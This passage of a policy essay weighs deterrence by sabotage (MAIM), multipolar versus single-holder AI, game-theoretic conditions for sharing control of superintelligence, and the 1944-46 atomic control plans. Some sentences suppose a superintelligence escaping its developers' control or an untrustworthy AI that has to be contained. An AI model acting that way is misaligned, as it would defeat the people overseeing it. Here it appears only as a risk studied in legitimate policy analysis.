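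Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give such a fleet months or years to reach superintelligence, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. This is a good point about acts a state would never commit by accident, but companies automate research every day for ordinary commercial reasons. A rival state would have to decide when that work had become intolerable, and might decide much sooner than the company expected.

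Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of compute in one place. Rivals could see either one far more easily. But both sides would then have to give up the benefits of advanced AI along with its dangers, and governments unwilling to do so will ignore the line.

### Would sabotage work, and would it stop there?

Developers watch training runs closely and save copies along the way, so they can often undo tampering by returning to an earlier copy. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr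 of RAND recalls an objection he made earlier with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Slowing a project might be enough, though. In the earlier example, country B is six months behind country A, so delaying A by six months would let B catch up. But B would still be six months behind if A's saboteurs delayed B's project by just as long. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an ambitious state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which leaves less for research, and that the chip supply chain is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

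The RAND paper also asks why a state would stop voluntarily. Halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, so a government might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. This objection holds if the rival attacks only the project. Threatening to escalate by attacking other targets would add a real penalty for continuing, but it would also make war more likely.

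A state can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might well prefer the uncertain danger of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Attacks could also become more extreme over time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) favors deterrence over a race but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only option left, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. The RAND authors feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also expected the threat of attack to push states to move faster, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could probably block the attack.

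Hendrycks and Khoja would blame the aggressor if things went that far. They think a bid for total dominance may itself count as an act of war, and that attitudes will change once governments understand the stakes, as they did with nuclear weapons. Perhaps they will, but they have to change on both sides before the crisis. If Beijing regards a strike on a data center as self-defense and Washington regards it as an unprovoked attack on American soil, the strike could escalate to war in very few steps.

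Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that this dynamic slows AI by six months. But the second estimate already includes a six-month delay, so his figures imply a 42 percent chance of a delay and a 25 percent chance that the United States then backs down. If each estimate were ten points lower, the 25 percent would fall to 15.

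### Becoming harder to hurt

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse and protect its own. The United States would also keep up in AI, watch China's progress closely and prepare its infrastructure for attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, giving priority to surviving the transition in good condition over winning the race or slowing it down.

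The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will advance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one state subdue the rest. If so, Mazarr's plan is safer, because attacking data centers would be a terrible risk for little gain. MAIM has a purpose only if AI research accelerates as sharply as in the example of A and B. In that case, protected data centers would let the leader finish its bid for dominance undisturbed.

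MAIM could also undermine its creators' goal of keeping AI from terrorists. Delaney suggests that those who favor MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see and disrupt American projects. Weaker security might also make it easier for criminals to steal from those projects.

### One holder or several

Whether one holder or several would be better is a separate question from whether either arrangement could last. A single holder would have no rival to fight or outrun, so it could take the time to test its AI properly. But the few people in charge of it might rule permanently, since AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. A coup in that state would give the people who carried it out control of the world. An honest mistake could also harm the whole world, if the holder trusted the wrong AI or imposed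 a bad set of values and no other power was left to show an alternative. With several holders, the main dangers are war, haste and misuse, as described above.

Supporters of multipolar AI argue that people have studied the second set of dangers much more than the first, and that several powers may turn out to be the lesser evil.

The case for several AI powers depends partly on the claim that rivals check each other. This is truer of how states treat each other than of how they treat their own citizens. American power limited what the Soviet Union could do abroad during the Cold War, but it didn't bring Soviet citizens free elections. Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic republic with internal checks, but nobody has been able to test whether any constitution would restrain people who controlled all advanced AI.

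Some also argue that systems made of separate parts survive failures better. They cite seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each program access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one can't reach the rest. Vehicles using it withstood professional hackers in tests for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But the programs stay apart because they all run under one core that none of them can overrule. Sovereign states have nothing like it, so a pandemic that started in one country would reach the others.

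Having several AIs of different designs also raises the chance that at least one is trustworthy, and people could side with that one in a conflict. If each of three AIs independently has a 70 percent chance of being trustworthy, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one is trustworthy, but also a 66 percent chance that at least one isn't. So the benefit depends on whether a trustworthy AI, with human help, could contain an untrustworthy one, which is an empirical question about attack and defense. It also depends on the designs being different. If rivals keep up by stealing each other's models, their AIs will share the same flaws.

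Supporters also hope that AI will let competitors cooperate without a higher authority. AI agents could find and negotiate deals with little effort, and programs able to read each other's code could check in advance whether the other would honor an agreement. Whether this is feasible is partly an engineering question. Brundage notes that researchers currently struggle to understand what happens inside AI systems, even with full access. Rival governments would be especially reluctant to share the code of military systems. A government could also show its rival one program and run another.

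The last empirical claim is that defenders can keep up with attackers. Rewards for reporting software flaws, AI that searches for them, and intelligence agencies that disclose the ones they know about could all make computers safer. The claim is plausible for software, which a company can repair in a day, but much harder to believe for a new virus, because people would need vaccines.

Even if these questions were fully answered, the choice would still depend on values. Delaney points out that reasonable people disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be for the long-term future and about how much they would mind sharing that future with China. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than a nuclear war that humanity survives will accept more risk to keep several AI powers. The case for several powers seems fairly strong if the alternative is a single government answerable to nobody.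 It is weakest if one small group could use leaked AI to kill millions.

### How long competition could last

A single holder could use its power to keep its position, while competitors would have to avoid disaster every year. If the chance of a catastrophic war were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 63 percent. The competition might also end because one side wins or because the competitors agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union coexisted for more than forty years, but treaties limited some of their nuclear weapons for about the last twenty.

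Those who expect AI powers to coexist don't rely on competition alone either. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Delaney thinks that without verification, each side would be tempted to break out in secret before the other did. Mazarr's plan starts with mutual promises. Under MAIM, a leading state would have to leave its most valuable projects open to attack, while Mazarr would let it protect them and asks it to give up only the option of striking first.

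## Whether a leading state would share control

Under joint control, a leading state would give up far more than under MAIM or Mazarr's plan, because it would have to hand over its most advanced AI. Many people think no leading state would ever do this. They argue that the lead is too valuable to give away and that a state can't take back what it has shared. They also argue that its partners might cheat, with no world government to punish them, and that politicians who gave up the lead would lose support at home.

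### The case for refusal

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump on the value of leading in AI: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This lead may be harder to give up than the atomic lead was. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the atomic negotiations of the 1940s, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much to a state's power once it has enough to survive an attack and strike back. They see no obvious plateau like this for AI, so a leading state might always gain by staying ahead. That gain would matter less if, as Fearon expects, nuclear arsenals survive advanced AI.

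Sharing is also hard to undo. If a joint project collapsed, the other members would keep much of what they had learned, and the leader would return to the race without its lead. The leader could reduce this risk by sharing in stages, admitting inspectors first and granting votes later. But refusing to share can also be irreversible, because a state that keeps racing and loses control of its AI can no longer accept the deal it rejected.

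A partner might sign an agreement, wait for the leader to slow down, and carry on in secret. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that neither country can sensibly hold back unless it is fairly confident that the other is doing the same. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks this is possible without trust or perfect inspections, as long as cheating is risky and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice.

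Courts and police enforce contracts within a country, but no court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI. States usually rely on sanctions instead, and *Against racing to AGI* concedes that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to hold a major power to an AI agreement.

Domestic politics can also discourage a leading state from sharing control. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, note that an American governing party faces a presidential election every four years and may put winning it ahead of the country's long-term interests. But voters don't always favor racing. They cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Even people who want a halt may not want foreign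 governments to have a vote over American AI.

### How a bargain that suits everyone can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two equally strong countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. Each expects 30 from fighting (half of 100, minus 20), so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30. The lack of a world government doesn't explain why they would fail to agree on such a division, because a settlement needs no outside enforcement as long as neither side will later want to break it.

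Fearon found two convincing explanations. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate them. The other is the commitment problem, in which at least one side would have a reason to break a deal.

Commitment problems are worst when a large shift in power is about to happen quickly. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each of them 100. If they fight today, each has an even chance of taking all 1,000, so each expects 400 after the cost of the war. Next year, A will be strong enough to seize everything. To avoid a war now, A would promise B 45 a year, and B would prefer that total of 450 to fighting. But once A is stronger, it has no reason to keep paying. B can count on at most this year's 100, so it attacks. If A were growing stronger slowly,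 B would lose little by waiting, and A could compensate it out of each year's income.

A state on its way to a decisive lead in AI may sincerely promise not to exploit its rivals. But Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides know such a promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay, gives this as a significant reason to fear a pre-emptive war before advanced AI arrives.

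If the leader does share control, it has the same problem with its partners. Sharing makes them stronger, and once they have caught up, they may not keep the promises they made while they were behind. Fearon attributes some wars over strategic territory to commitment problems, and advanced AI resembles strategic territory because whoever holds it can demand more in the next negotiation.

### A condition for sharing

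A self-interested state should share if

(1 − j)[(1 − d)S + dB] > (1 − r)[pW + (1 − p)L]

The left-hand side is the value of sharing, and the right-hand side is the value of racing. A catastrophe has a value of zero on both sides. Sharing still ends in catastrophe with probability j, and the partner successfully cheats with probability d. S is the value of sharing with an honest partner, and B is the value of sharing with one that cheats. Racing ends in catastrophe with probability r. If it doesn't, the state wins with probability p, and W and L are the values of winning and losing.

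In this invented example, winning is worth 100, losing 10, an equal share 55, and sharing with a partner who cheats 10. The partner has a 10 percent chance of cheating successfully, and the agreement carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, which is worth 0. Sharing is then worth 0.95 × (0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 10), or about 48.

| Chance of winning the race | Value of racing if there is no catastrophe | The state accepts an equal share if the race's risk of catastrophe is |
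|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82 | above about 41% |
| 50% | 55 | above about 13% |
| 20% | 28 | anything, even zero |

Both states have to prefer sharing control to racing. In this example, the follower, with a 20 percent chance of winning, would refuse to share only if it distrusted the leader a great deal. Even in a race with no risk of catastrophe, it would prefer to share unless it thought the leader had more than a 57 percent chance of cheating successfully.

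The leader is much harder to satisfy than the follower, and better inspections alone would not be enough. Even if its partner could not cheat at all, the risk of catastrophe above which the leader accepts would fall only from 41 to 36 percent. Better terms lower this threshold more. If the leader's share is worth 80 and the follower's 30, the leader accepts once the risk exceeds about 15 percent, and the follower once it exceeds 5 percent. With these values, some division suits both states whenever the risk is above about 13 percent, however far ahead the leader is.

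As in Fearon's argument about territory, a bargain usually exists but is hard to sustain. The leader can insist on 80 percent today because it is ahead. After a few years of joint work, the follower will have caught up and will probably want half.

The result also depends on how bad losing is. If nuclear weapons keep the loser safe, losing might be worth 40 instead of 10, and an equal share 70 instead of 55. If being cheated by a partner also leaves the state with 40, the leader's threshold drops from 41 to about 28 percent. People who doubt that AI will bring dominance therefore have more reason to be hopeful about sharing.

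### When racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is much riskier than its supporters think. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner military dominance and that governments know this. But the prospect of that dominance gives rivals the motive to attack that MAIM relies on. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be ruinous, and the sudden leap in ability that dominance requires would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the United States won the race and kept control of the AI, the concentration of power at home could destroy the democracy that supporters of the race want to protect.

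Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion in steps. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It then lowers the payoff when both race, because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone, because dominance is doubtful. Finally, it raises the payoff for mutual restraint, because cooperation has its own benefits. With the final payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival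 will do the same. The payoffs are illustrative, so the exact threshold means little, but the exercise shows how the same choice can look hopeless or fairly easy depending on how bad a government thinks a race would be. The paper takes no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race. It argues that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a rational state that builds superintelligence anyway. Suppose American leaders are about to finish one and see a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If they stop, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build one. They consider that equally bad, because China's AI would either escape control or leave the United States at China's mercy. Building is the safer choice for them, although it endangers everyone else. An agreement would only have to bring the chance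 of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent for them to stop.

The leader might also have to fight to finish its project. Katzke and Futerman think it could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. It might keep the project secret, but the data centers are probably too large to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be too close for the leader to slow down for safety.

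Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Politicians may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Suppose a leader puts the risk of losing control at 15 percent and the risk of a catastrophic war at 20 percent. The combined risk of catastrophe is 32 percent. With the invented values above, that risk is too low for the leader to accept an equal share, but easily high enough for it to accept a deal worth 80 to it and 30 to the follower.

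All this depends on what governments believe. A president who thinks AI will decide who rules the world, but sees only a 2 percent chance of losing control of it, will still want to race. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think losing control of such an AI would be disastrous, and some reasons to think a race makes that more likely. They don't estimate how likely it is, and experts disagree widely. A ruler who expects to control the AI personally may even see the concentration of power at home as a benefit.

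### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle like Fearon's. Building weapons is expensive, so rivals should often prefer to agree on limits, yet they seldom do. They argue that the main obstacle is that inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is complying may also reveal how to attack it. They find evidence of this in cases as different as Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War and great-power competition in the 1920s and 1930s.

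An inspector checking an AI data center might learn where its power supply is vulnerable or what work it does for the armed forces, either of which would help a rival plan sabotage.

Under the condition for sharing, inspections can be too weak or too strong. For example, racing is worth 44 to a state that has an even chance of winning a race with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If weak inspections leave its partner a 30 percent chance of cheating successfully, sharing is worth about 39, and the state refuses. Very thorough inspections might cut the chance of cheating to 2 percent but reveal so much that a devastating attack becomes more likely, which raises the agreement's risk of catastrophe from 5 to 20 percent. Sharing is then worth about 43, and the state still refuses. It accepts only a level of inspection between these two, such as the one in the table, where a 10 percent chance of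 cheating and a 5 percent risk of catastrophe make sharing worth 48. If Coe and Vaynman are right, states often can't find such a level.

Some technologies are easier to inspect than others. Long-range ballistic missiles look different from most civilian equipment and have few other uses, so states have managed to limit them. Anti-satellite weapons are hard to tell apart from ordinary spacecraft, and the superpowers failed to limit them during the Cold War. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general would be hard to limit, because armies and businesses use much the same systems for many purposes. They think superintelligence would be easier, because a project to build it would need unusually large data centers, which a state could keep apart from the computers that serve its armed forces.

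Control works only while frontier training can be distinguished from other computing. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed. Companies may also use the same chips to train a model one month and serve customers the next.

Better monitoring technology won't necessarily make a leading state more willing to share control. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI could make it easier to check compliance, but that a rival could use the same information to gain a military advantage. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, says some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other was its equal and could destroy it. A state that hopes for a lasting monopoly on AI has no such reason to accept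 limits.

### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

The table suggests that states should bargain early. A state with an even chance of winning accepts an equal share once the risk reaches 13 percent, while one that expects to win does not accept until it reaches 41 percent.

Roussel and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a more formal model. Two states each choose whether to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause and put safety first. In the model's winner-takes-all race between evenly matched states, each will pause if the other does, as long as both think losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If the outcome depends more on luck, this threshold falls to about 0.8, because a state gains less by cutting corners.

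Uncertainty about who will win helps bargaining only if both sides admit to it. If each state privately gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning, no division in the invented example will satisfy both until the risk of catastrophe exceeds 41 percent. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and it is likely in AI because each government knows more about its own projects than about its rival's. Another drawback of bargaining early, while nobody knows who will win, is that powerful AI may still be far enough away that few politicians take the danger seriously.

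In the model, the leader is easier to persuade than the follower, the reverse of the invented example. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it will join a mutual pause even if losing control would be only 4 percent as bad as winning would be good. The follower will join only if losing control would be about three times as bad as winning would be good. The leader is so willing because "pausing" in this model means advancing more carefully, so both states slow down and the leader still wins four times out of five. It would lose that advantage if it took an equal share in a joint project.

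A leading state therefore has much less reason to refuse mutual limits than to refuse joint control. The follower has more reason to be suspicious of limits, because they could keep it in second place. It might ask for something in return, such as a share of the profits or a vote on when the limits should end.

### Could AI help states bind themselves?

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might allow countries to make binding commitments. A leading state could then promise not to exploit its advantage, and its rivals could believe the promise. They note that binding commitments would also make threats more credible, so they could help a state coerce others as well as cooperate with them.

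Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment device could work when states think their survival is at stake. A government that breaks a public promise loses some credibility, but it will accept that loss if the alternative is conquest. This is a strong objection to penalties, but a weaker one to arrangements that make breaking the promise physically difficult, such as Forethought's plan to divide the model weights among the members.

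Timing is a bigger problem for commitments that depend on AGI. The leader would probably be the first to have an AI capable of enforcing an agreement. Its rivals would have to trust an enforcer that the leader had built, and do so before the leader became dominant, which might leave very little time.

### When the choice belongs to a company

Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so for now they make some of the decisions about sharing control. A company can sell its AI abroad, invite outside testers or publish its model weights, unless its government forbids it. Publishing the weights is about the least reversible form of sharing, and it requires no treaty. But a company can't promise that its government will never seize its data centers, and it can't make other companies follow its example. Only the host government can offer foreign states a secure vote over the country's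 AI systems or hand those systems to an international body.

Companies and governments may also want different things. Suppose three equally good American companies share the 80 percent chance of winning in the invented example, and one Chinese company has the other 20 percent. Each American company then has about a 27 percent chance. If all four would share equally, and the other values stay the same, each American company agrees to share once the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 15 percent. The US government, which doesn't mind which American company wins, agrees only once the risk exceeds 41 percent.

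A similar disagreement arose in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier". According to Wagman, Amodei wants action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including with China. Wagman thinks the last step is by far the hardest and may determine whether the others can work. She also grants that it is fair to wonder whether leading companies that ask everyone to slow down are protecting their position. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader would have that same reason to favor a pause.

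The decision to share control will probably pass to governments once they believe that AI affects their survival. They will then have the authority to make a binding offer, but also the strongest reasons not to make one. An American government that wanted to share control would still need the cooperation of the companies that own the technology and employ the people who understand it. The government did not have this problem in 1946, because it owned the atomic project.

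## The plans for international control of atomic energy, 1944 to 1946

In June 1946 the United States offered to turn its atomic plants over to an international authority and, eventually, to dispose of its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a rare moment in history because influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. The proposals that led up to the offer over the previous two years differed on who would own the mines and plants, when the United States would give up its bombs, and who would punish a country that cheated.

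### The first proposals

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the subject a year before the first bomb test. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and set out his argument in a July memorandum for Roosevelt. Bohr expected an arms race after the war. To prevent one, he wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about its bomb project and start talks on international control. He called for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. He did not explain how inspections would work or what would happen to existing plants and weapons.

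Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson in September 1944. They thought other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not keep the world's uranium to itself. They proposed sharing the science with every country, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organization carry out inspections.

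In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, Bush turned these ideas into a staged plan. A United Nations agency would first spread scientific information, and scientists would get free access to basic research everywhere. UN inspectors would then begin work while countries gradually disclosed their raw materials and plants, and finally their most secret practical knowledge. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

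Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a modified version of Bush's plan in December. He had taken a harder line until he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. A committee under two of his officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, wrote the State Department's official plan. This plan kept Bush's stages but allowed each one to begin before the previous one was complete. Both plans were for mutual limits, since each country would keep its own atomic industry and admit inspectors to it.

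Byrnes took the plan to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow that month. The Soviet Union agreed that the UN should create an Atomic Energy Commission to work out proposals, but insisted that the Commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The US Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, explains that the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, whereas most countries in the General Assembly were closer to the United States. In return, the Soviet Union accepted an American demand that the Commission's work proceed by stages, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a Congressional Research Service study. The General Assembly set up the twelve-member Commission in January 1946 without a dissenting vote and asked it for proposals to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and to protect countries that complied from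 those that cheated.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

Byrnes also asked Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, to chair a committee on what the United States should propose. Its members included Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project. The committee asked five consultants for technical advice. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer, and their physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Their work appeared in March 1946 as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

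The consultants rejected the simplest plan, which would have let every country develop atomic energy, forbidden it to make bombs, and sent inspectors to check. A reactor that runs on uranium also makes plutonium, which can go into another reactor or into a bomb. Civilian and military programs share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to track the material through every mine, refinery and plant, and work out what each owner meant to do with it. This would require a great many foreign inspectors in every country, and the consultants thought Americans would dislike that as much as anyone.

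They also doubted that the inspectors would be good enough. Atomic science was changing quickly, and talented scientists would not want to spend their careers as policemen. An agency that only inspected would soon know less than the people it inspected, and might not recognize a new way of making a bomb. Each country would also suspect the others of diverting plutonium, which would give it a reason to start its own secret program.

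The consultants proposed to forbid countries from mining uranium or running reactors that make plutonium, whatever the purpose, and to leave this work to an international agency. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspectors can spot a forbidden operation much more easily than the misuse of a permitted one. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful uses, an inspector who finds a mine still has to discover where the ore goes, but if only the agency may mine it, anyone else's mine is already a violation. The consultants conceded that a country might hide a single illegal site. But they thought a secret program big enough to be a threat would be impossible to conceal, because it would need so many large and unusual operations, from the mine to the bomb.

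### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, operate the mines and refineries, and hold the stocks. It would also own and run all the plants that made material suitable for bombs. These included reactors that produced plutonium, like those at Hanford, Washington, and plants that separated the explosive form of uranium, like those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Authority would also do research on atomic explosives, because it needed to be the first to know if something previously harmless had become dangerous.

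Countries and private companies could keep the activities that the consultants considered safe. They could run small research reactors, produce radioactive materials for science and industry, and, after some years, operate power stations. The Authority would approve the designs, lease out the fuel and send visitors, many of them researchers or engineers who would help as well as check. The consultants wanted to leave as much as possible in national and private hands because they feared giving the Authority more power than security required.

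Much of this depended on "denaturing", contaminating reactor fuel so that it could produce power but not explode. The consultants believed that denaturing would be hard to reverse and that any attempt to do so would be easy to detect. They were wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe state that denaturing of this kind isn't technically possible, and Wu noted in 1972 that nobody had yet demonstrated it. Without denaturing, many of the "safe" power stations would have been dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run them itself or inspect them much more closely.

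The consultants were also too confident that geologists knew enough about where uranium occurred to make control of the deposits manageable. Prospectors later found it in places where no one had expected it. Both mistakes would have made the Authority's job harder, but they aren't a reason to prefer the simpler plan, because inspectors working without an Authority would have faced the same unexpected mines and usable fuel.

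A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies. The consultants left the voting rules to the negotiators. Their plan was for joint control, since countries would lose the legal right to own the dangerous parts of the industry.

### A balance of plants

A country could still send its army to seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants didn't think UN guards could prevent this, because any guard force would be little more than a token against the host's army. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* instead proposed a "strategic balance", in which the Authority would spread its reactors, separation plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one country seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs and need not fall behind.

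The Authority would also keep its stocks small and design its plants to be hard to convert to making weapons. The consultants estimated that a country that seized them would need at least a year to make enough bombs to matter in a war. Other countries would see the seizure at once and have that year to respond.

Wu repeats a story that one of the consultants used to explain this. The ruler of an imaginary country, Ruritania, decides to cheat, sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff, and has scientists start removing the contaminant from the fuel. They need about a year to produce a bomb. In the meantime, the other members ask what has happened to the inspectors, get no satisfactory answer, and go to war with conventional weapons, first bombing the atomic plant from the air.

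The plan would therefore have warned countries but relied on them to act. Acheson and Conant described it as mainly a warning device, and Lilienthal agreed. When critics later complained that this wasn't secure enough, Acheson and Lilienthal replied that no plan could be completely secure.

The balance was also meant to reassure countries other than the United States, since all the large plants in 1946 were American. The consultants acknowledged that other countries had no protection against atomic attack except America's peaceful intentions, or whatever they could build in secret. Countries that feared the United States would feel safer only once the Authority operated similar plants inside their own borders.

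### The American position during the transition

The consultants had not planned to say much about how the world would get from an American monopoly to international control, but Acheson's committee made them address it. Bush pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show how Americans would fare if another country double-crossed them. The consultants worried that a timetable written in Washington would look like distrust. But they expected someone else would write one if they refused, so they added a fourth section on the transition to their report.

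Section IV of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* states unusually plainly what a leading state would lose by sharing control. The consultants assumed that the American monopoly could not last, and thought the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, whatever the United States did. International control would probably end the monopoly somewhat sooner. Once the plan was in full operation, no country would own atomic bombs, the material for them or the plants that produced it, and nearly all the American advantage would be gone.

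The monopoly consisted of knowledge and physical plants, and the United States would give these up at different speeds. It would release the knowledge in steps, starting with some theory, which the members of the UN Commission would need right away to understand and judge a plan. The Authority would need practical information about each field when it took that field over, starting with raw materials. Information about weapon design could wait until the Authority was ready to study weapons, perhaps many years later.

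To show that the first step was safe, the consultants relied on the work of a committee of seven senior scientists from the bomb project. In December 1945 the committee had sorted the project's secrets into those the United States should publish immediately, those it should publish eventually for its own benefit, and those it should keep until effective international control existed. The UN Commission would need nothing from the last group and only about a third of the middle one. The consultants admitted that a country acting in bad faith could use even this information to speed up a bomb program, but they thought it might save a year or so, or no time at all.

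Plants would take much longer to share than information. The Authority's first job would be to survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium, and other countries would get large plants only as the Authority built them. Until then, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos would remain on American soil. The consultants wrote that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". In the letter accompanying the report, Acheson added that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened, and that the American government would decide when to stop.

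These terms required the United States to give up fairly little at the start and made the plan easy for it to abandon. They were much less attractive to the Soviet Union. The balance of plants meant to protect other countries would not exist until late in the transition, and until then those countries would still depend on American good intentions. They would also have to open their uranium deposits to the Authority early on. The consultants understood that the order and timing of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but they left both to the negotiators, arguing that the finished system would work equally well under any schedule.

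### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing. In exchange, Baruch assured the committee in writing that there would be no treaty or release of secrets without safeguards, and no agreement without the consent of Congress.

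The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in July 1946, gave Congress a similar power. It prohibited the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act also provided that an approved international agreement would override it. So Congress hadn't ruled out international control, but a president could not establish it alone.

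Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report that others had written and published. He revised the plan with a team of mostly bankers and presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the UN Commission on June 14.

His main addition was punishment. The consultants had left enforcement out because they considered it a political question. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five offenses:

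1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
2. possessing or separating material for one illegally
3. seizing the Authority's property, or property it had licensed
4. deliberately interfering with its work
5. running a dangerous project without its permission

Baruch insisted that penalties be swift and certain, and that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape them. He argued there would be no time for a long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had made secret preparations. He mentioned trying individuals under the principles the Allies were applying to Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, but he knew the final penalty might have to be war.

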